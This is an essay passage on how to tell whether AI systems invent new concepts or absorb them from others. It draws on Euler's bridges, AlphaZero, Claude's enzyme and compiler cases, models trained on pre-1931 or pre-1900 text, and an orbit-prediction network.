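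A new proof doesn't have to contain a new concept. In the eighteenth century, the people of Königsberg wondered whether anyone could walk through the city and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The walk can be proved impossible by listing all 5,040 possible orders of the bridges and checking that each one requires a jump from one part of the city to another. But this proof doesn't help anyone work out whether such a walk is possible in another city.

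In the 1730s, Leonhard Euler found a better way to tell whether a walk could cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once. Each time a walker passes through a part of the city, she uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. Any part with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends. Königsberg had four such parts, with 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges, and a walk has only one start and one end, so no such walk was possible. Counting the connections at each point works for any city, and mathematicians now use the idea on many kinds of network.

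Lean would accept both proofs because it checks only whether the steps are valid. It doesn't distinguish a proof that introduces a concept that will be useful for 300 years from one that consists of 5,040 lines of checking. Under the intermediate standard, a new concept must be useful beyond the case that prompted it, so the best evidence would be other mathematicians or other AI systems using an idea from one of the 722 manuscripts on a different problem. That would take more than a few months.

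The best evidence I know of that a machine has formed concepts nobody gave it comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, given only the rules. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that guided its play but were missing from human games. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind.

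The evidence is weak because the study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The concepts also apply only to chess, and AlphaZero can't use them to think about anything else, which Shea's definition requires it to be able to do. But AlphaZero worked out these abstract ideas without learning them from anyone, and the people then learned them from AlphaZero rather than the other way round.

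### Telling an invented idea from a received one

It is much harder to rule out that a language model got its idea from somebody else. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

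Claude could have received the main idea from the group, added something important to it, or reached it by another route. The announcement alone doesn't show which of these happened. The fact that the finding was new to science doesn't show this either, because unpublished work is also new to science.

Howard gave an example with clearer evidence. Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, without giving it the source code of any existing compiler. According to Howard, Chris Lattner, who created one of the most widely used compilers, noticed that Claude's version included an odd design choice that he had made himself and now regards as a mistake. Two programmers working separately are less likely to make the same odd mistake than to reach the same correct answer, so the match suggests copying. Claude had no access to Lattner's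 code while it worked, but its training data had included that code many times.

Feng and colleagues worried about the same thing in mathematics and called it "subconscious plagiarism", a term from research on people. In 1989, the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had small groups take turns naming things such as sports or musical instruments. When participants later had to come up with new examples, they sometimes gave one that another member had already named. Similarly, a scientist who believes an idea is her own may have heard it at a conference five years ago.

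It is easier to test whether an AI model needed other people's ideas than whether a person did. Nobody can find out whether Darwin would have thought of natural selection without reading Malthus, but researchers can run the same model a hundred times with the Copenhagen group's messages and a hundred times without them. If the idea appears in 40 of the first hundred runs and none of the second, the model needed the messages to produce it. This method works only for what people tell a model during a conversation. To test the effect of texts in its training data, researchers would have to train the model again without them.

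### Models that have read only old texts

Some researchers now train models only on material from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis has suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would face nearly the same task as physicists did, because both would start from the same published work. The test would also be very hard. Thousands of physicists could read those texts and hardly any of them got close, so a model that failed would have done no worse than most experts of the time.

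Several such models exist. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released *talkie*, which was trained on English text from before 1931. When they showed it a few short programs in Python, which first appeared in 1991, it could occasionally write another program, usually a single line or a small change to an example. It did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web. This is about step two on the four-step scale, since the researchers explained the new system through examples, which the model had to adapt.

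Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's idea with a much smaller model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of experiments that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. He reported a few striking answers, such as that light comes in definite quantities of energy, and many that made little sense. I wouldn't read much into the good ones. A model that produces enough varied answers will sometimes produce one that a modern reader recognises and picks out. Hla also gave the model a large hint by choosing the experiments. In 1900 nobody knew which of the many puzzling results in physics would matter, just as Gick and Holyoak's students didn't know which story to use until someone told them.

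Later knowledge can also get into a training set of old text, because an old book may have a modern introduction or a scanned newspaper may have the wrong date. An early version of *talkie* had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. A single page about curved space could ruin a test of whether a model can come up with general relativity. There is also less old text to train on, so a model may fail because it has had too little practice with language, rather than because it can't form the concept.

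A cleaner method is to use data that contain no words. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits of planets. It learned to predict where a planet would go next very accurately, but without forming anything like Newton's concept of gravity. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had formed such a concept. The forces it predicted followed no sensible law, and the law that best fitted them changed from one set of solar systems to another.

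People also predicted orbits for a long time without finding the law behind them. Johannes Kepler published accurate rules for planetary orbits in 1609, and many able astronomers used them before Newton's law of gravity appeared in 1687. The network was also small and had only one kind of experience, whereas Newton knew about falling objects and Galileo's work. The network's failure shows that good predictions aren't evidence of a new concept, in machines or in people, but it doesn't show that larger systems can't form one.

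An experiment could put people and AI systems in the same position by testing both in a simulated laboratory where objects obey a made-up law. The law would involve a hidden quantity unlike anything in physics, so neither the volunteers nor the models could have read about it. Both would get the same apparatus and several weeks to use it, and would then have to predict what happens in a second laboratory where the same quantity affects quite different objects. A person or model that had only fitted the first laboratory's results would fail in the second.

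According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Its old rule of keeping only tasks that at least two people in ten can solve in a short session will be hard to apply. The foundation would need problems for which a fifth of the public can form a new concept in that time, and no psychologist has yet found one.
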